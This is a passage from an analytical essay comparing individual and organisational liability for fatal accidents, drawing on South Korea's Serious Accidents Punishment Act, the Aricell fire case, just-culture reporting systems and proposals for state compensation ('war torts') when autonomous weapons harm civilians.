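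Neither outcome was likely to deter everyone whose decisions mattered. A future supervisor who has read about Kaluza's years under indictment may stop and telephone an engineer after seeing a strange reading. But fear of prison does little to deter someone who believes the well is safe. A presidential commission traced most of the mistakes to failures of management, including changes to the well's design in its last weeks that nobody had properly assessed. Prosecutors charged no one with manslaughter over those decisions, so engineers and managers ashore learned mainly that the men on the rig would be prosecuted instead of them.

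BP's penalty for the Deepwater Horizon disaster was about a third of the group's 2012 profit, which is large enough for a board to notice. An earlier fine was too small for that. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the subsidiary that ran the refinery paid a criminal fine of $50 million, roughly the whole group's profit for one day in 2009. The subsidiary was still on probation when the Deepwater Horizon caught fire. The fine had evidently not fixed the group's problems, though no one can tell how much worse its record would have been without it.

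### South Korea's law for chief executives

The best large test of personal liability for chief executives comes from South Korea. Its older safety law punished whoever had broken a safety rule. Companies had usually delegated safety to site managers, plant managers or safety executives, so the chief executive escaped punishment (Kim, 2024). According to the research institute of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (2025), legislators modelled a new law on Britain's 2007 Act but added criminal liability for the person at the top.

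The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) applies to whoever represents a business and has general authority over it. That person must set up a safety system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, carry out government safety orders, and manage the business so that it obeys safety law. The duties extend to contractors' workers in places the company actually controls. If a breach leads to a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won ($750,000). The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won unless it supervised the work properly. It may also owe victims up to five times their losses if the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent.

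An executive is therefore guilty of failing to manage safety, not merely of being in charge when somebody died. The definition weakens this by also covering a person who has corresponding charge of safety, which gives a company a reason to appoint a safety chief and hope that prosecutors charge only that person.

The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and for large construction projects. It has covered smaller firms since January 2024, but exempts those with fewer than five employees.

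### The Aricell fire

On 24 June 2024, lithium batteries exploded at Aricell's factory in Hwaseong. The fire killed 23 workers, 17 of them Chinese. The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO's sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case* reports that 20 of the dead had come to the factory through an illegal labour supply arrangement, and that the company had held no fire drills.

In September 2025 a court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years in prison, the heaviest punishment under the Act so far. His son, who ran operations, also got 15 years. The father's lawyers argued that he was chief executive only in name, but the judges rejected this. The appeal court also treated him as the responsible executive, although it found too little evidence that he had handed much of the business to his son in order to evade responsibility.

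The appeal court cut the father's sentence to four years and the son's to seven. On 20 October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld both sentences and the company's fine of 800 million won, according to The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026). The court agreed that the company's risk assessment rules did not adequately address the danger of lithium explosions.

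The reductions had two main causes. The appeal judges overturned some charges, including those against the son over emergency exits. Rescuers found 21 of the dead in a second-floor work area where partitions cut off access to the exit, but the judges read the regulations as requiring an exit for each building, not each floor. The judges also gave credit for settlements with the victims' families. Paying the families was right, but a poorer defendant could not have shortened his sentence that way.

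In this case, delegation did not remove accountability. The son, who was closer to the work, received the longer sentence, but the father also went to prison for his own failure to manage the danger. The company's fine came to about 35 million won ($26,000) for each death.

Few executives have been punished so severely. Of the 24 executives who received final convictions in the second half of 2025, one went to prison, according to Hwang (2026) in the newspaper Kukmin Ilbo. In the next six months, the figure was one out of 39 executives and managers, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). Over the year, two out of 63 went to prison, and nearly all the others received suspended sentences.

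Cases also move slowly. Parliament's research service counted 1,252 of them in August 2025, and 73% were unresolved, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The acquittal rate was 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for criminal cases generally. An executive who knew these figures could reasonably expect an accident to lead to a long investigation and a suspended sentence.

### Whether deaths at work fell

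The labour ministry counts deaths in which the employer may have broken safety law. Hwang gives full-year totals, and Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives totals for the first nine months.

| Year | Whole year | January to September |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 644 | 510 |
| 2023 | 598 | 459 |
| 2024 | 589 | 443 |
| 2025 | 605 | 457 |
| 2026 | | 366 |

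The series starts in the year the Act took effect, so it offers no earlier period for comparison. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) shows that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, an average fall of about 6% a year before the Act. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of deaths fell by about 2% a year. The two series measure different things, but they give no sign that the Act sped up the decline in its first four years.

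The 20% fall in 2026 is much larger. It came in the Act's fifth year, and Xinhua attributes it to stricter inspections and greater workplace safety efforts. Building sites accounted for most of the fall, while deaths in manufacturing rose, partly because a factory fire in March killed 14 people. Executives' fear of prosecution may have contributed, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the inspections using these totals.

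A better method is to compare firms that the law covered with firms that it did not yet cover. If deaths fall by a tenth in both groups, the fall is not evidence that the law worked. Park, Woo and Lee made this comparison in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, using national statistics for 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths attributable to the Act, though occupational disease fell in construction. Their study covers only two years of enforcement. Smaller firms also knew that the law would soon apply to them, and if they had already started to improve, the comparison would understate the law's effect.

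Su Hwan Chung, an economist at the state-funded Korea Development Institute (KDI), reached a more favourable result in a study of the Act's effects on the labour market. The news agency Newspim (2026) reports that Chung used labour ministry statistics to estimate that the death rate from falls, collisions and getting caught in machinery dropped by 13.2% after the Act. Deaths from other accidents did not clearly fall. Companies employed about 20% more safety staff in 2022 and nearly 40% more in 2024, but many building firms gave the role to someone who already had another job.

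Chung also found that employment in dangerous occupations shrank relative to safer ones. Some of the lower death rate could therefore come from a smaller share of people working in dangerous jobs, rather than from any job becoming safer. An earlier Korean reform had a similar side effect. After the government made firms legally accountable in 2017 for the safety of contract workers on their premises, the affected firms used 18.1% fewer of them, according to Ha (2021) in *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*. The contract workers who lost these jobs benefited only if they found safer ones elsewhere.

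The extension to small firms in 2024 is another rough test. Deaths at newly covered firms fell 7%, from an average of 371 a year in the two years before to 345 in the two years after, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026). At firms too small for the Act, deaths rose from 88 in 2024 to 116 in 2025. These figures suggest the law may have helped, but Hwang reports that a construction slump had shifted work from large projects to small repairs, which would produce part of the same pattern.

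Most likely, the Act made companies spend more on safety and modestly reduced the most common kinds of fatal accident. Critics sometimes make it look less effective. A Herald Business report on the Act's first three years argues that it failed because deaths from work rose from 2,016 in 2023 to 2,098 in 2024, but only 827 of the 2,098 people died in accidents. Most of the others died of diseases, many of which take years to develop.

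*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) offers one explanation for a modest effect. In its game-theoretic model, punishing executives more heavily does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the number of accidents also depends on how much control executives have over what workers do.

On 1 October 2026, South Korea's parliament approved fines of up to 5% of annual operating profit for companies that break safety rules and have three or more workers die in accidents within a year, as The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill introducing profit-based penalties over workplace deaths* (2026) reports. A company with an operating profit of 1 trillion won could be fined 50 billion won, ten times the maximum fine for a death under the 2021 Act.

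### Just culture

Many safety specialists think that prosecutions lead to more deaths because they discourage people from reporting mistakes. They favour a "just culture", in which organisations punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest errors. The psychologist James Reason suggested telling these apart by asking whether an equally qualified person might have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the person who made it will not make the next person act any more safely.

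The best-known example of the harm a missing report can do comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The American government responded by setting up a reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976, removing the names from reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

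In 2001, Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers had filed about 15 reports in the year before, and filed 980 in the first year of the new system. Incidents had not become 65 times more common, so controllers must have been leaving many unreported. People can only correct faults they know about, though the increase in reports does not prove that there were fewer accidents afterwards.

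A case from medicine shows the danger of the opposite policy. In 2017 a nurse in Tennessee, RaDonda Vaught, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and she received three years' probation. The hospital, which had wrongly failed to report the error to regulators, faced no criminal charge. Vaught had overridden several warnings, so a prosecutor could argue that this was more than a slip. Even so, a nurse who followed the case could easily conclude that Vaught should have kept quiet.

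This objection is strong against prosecuting people who report their own errors, but much weaker against asking a signer to explain an approval. The signature is already on file, so the signer cannot hide the decision by staying silent. The greater danger is that executives who fear prosecution will avoid hearing about problems. Ignorance protects them if the law punishes only what they knew, as in the IG Farben case, but not under the Korean duty to maintain a working safety system, because ignorance of an obvious danger is evidence that the system has failed.

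People can also answer for a decision without facing punishment. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate errors openly, explain them to patients and offer compensation when care had been poor. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that monthly new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Other changes in Michigan's law and courts may have contributed to the fall. But the hospitals gave patients an explanation and money, two of the main things people want from a trial, without threatening doctors with prison.

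### State responsibility and war torts

In war, the state corresponds to the company. It is responsible under international law when conduct counts as the state's own and breaks one of its international obligations. The first element is usually easy to establish, because a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even against orders. A state that has broken an obligation owes full reparation, whether or not a soldier has been convicted.

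The second element causes more trouble. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines a base protected by an automated gun. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and ignore its warnings. The system identifies them as a threat, human sentries wrongly confirm it, and the commander approves the shooting.

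The villagers were civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether the state has broken the rule against attacking civilians if the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake. Some read the rule as absolute, so they think the state has broken it. Others think directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, and Pacholska finds modest support for this view in past decisions. If they are right, the state owes the survivors nothing under that rule. Pacholska concludes that this gap in state responsibility comes from an old uncertainty in the laws of war and would exist without AI. If a weapon could rewrite its own rules of operation, she would treat it as an agent of the state that fielded it, so the state would answer for its conduct.

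Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposes to fill the gap by making states pay compensation. Domestic courts developed much of modern tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs claim compensation, in response to injuries from industrial machines. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons need a similar law between states, because they will sometimes do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The state that used the weapon would be strictly liable for such serious harm, so the victims' side would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

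This approach is attractive because the party that gains from a dangerous weapon also pays for the weapon's mistakes. A state that had to pay each time it hit a wrong target would have a reason to test the weapon's software and keep the weapon out of crowded places. Crootof reserves criminal law for people who act wilfully, so an officer who knowingly sent out a defective weapon could still go to prison.

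The payments might be too small to change much. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, killing 290 people. The United States later paid $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting responsibility. At the higher rate, the 156 or more deaths at the school in Minab would cost about $47 million, which is less than half an hour of the American defence budget. Money would still matter to the families, who usually have nowhere to claim it. American law, for instance, bars lawsuits against the government over combat in wartime.

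The greater obstacle is that states would have to agree to war torts. They have shown little interest in binding rules that make them pay for harm, as Crootof acknowledges, and prefer voluntary payments that set no precedent. Compensation also would not explain why a building was on the target list. A government can pay every claim without letting anybody question the officer who approved the target, so a claims tribunal would need the power to demand the records.

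### Comparing the three arrangements

| | Individuals only | Organisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Affects the person deciding, if punishment is likely | Affects budgets, if the penalty is large enough | Can work where either alone is too weak |
| Learning | People may hide their errors | Lawyers may limit what staff disclose | Needs a protected safety investigation |
| Compensation | Few people could pay | The organisation usually can | The organisation pays |
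| Fairness | May punish the most junior person | Shareholders or taxpayers pay for managers' faults | Fairer, if each case rests on its own evidence |

Suppose a battery maker could remove a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal fire by spending 500 million won on exits and detectors. A fine of 800 million won, like Aricell's, adds only 8 million to the expected cost of doing nothing. The maximum fine of 5 billion adds 50 million. The fine alone would justify the spending only if it reached 50 billion won, and a small manufacturer would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Compensation and the loss of the factory also add to the expected cost, but may not bring it up to 500 million.

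Personal liability is most useful in a small, owner-run company, because the owner can leave creditors to bear a fine but cannot pass on a prison sentence. At a company the size of BP, a fine can be large enough to matter, but it is much harder to trace a death to one executive. The case for adding personal liability there is that the managers who save money on safety may have left by the time shareholders pay the fine.

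Individuals and organisations can both be punished, but for different things. Uber could have faced its own charges over the Tempe crash, alongside its test driver. The Aricell judgment comes closer to this approach, since it dealt separately with the executive who failed to manage the danger, his son, who ran the factory, and the company.

Learning is the hardest of the four aims to combine with punishment, because both depend on the same witnesses. Aviation manages this with an international rule that accident investigators must look for causes rather than assign blame, and must work separately from any court case. American law also bars lawyers from using the investigators' final report as evidence in a claim for damages. Police and prosecutors can still gather their own evidence. A pilot or engineer who talks to investigators still runs some risk, because countries differ in how well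 they protect interviews and cockpit recordings, and a judge can sometimes order their release.
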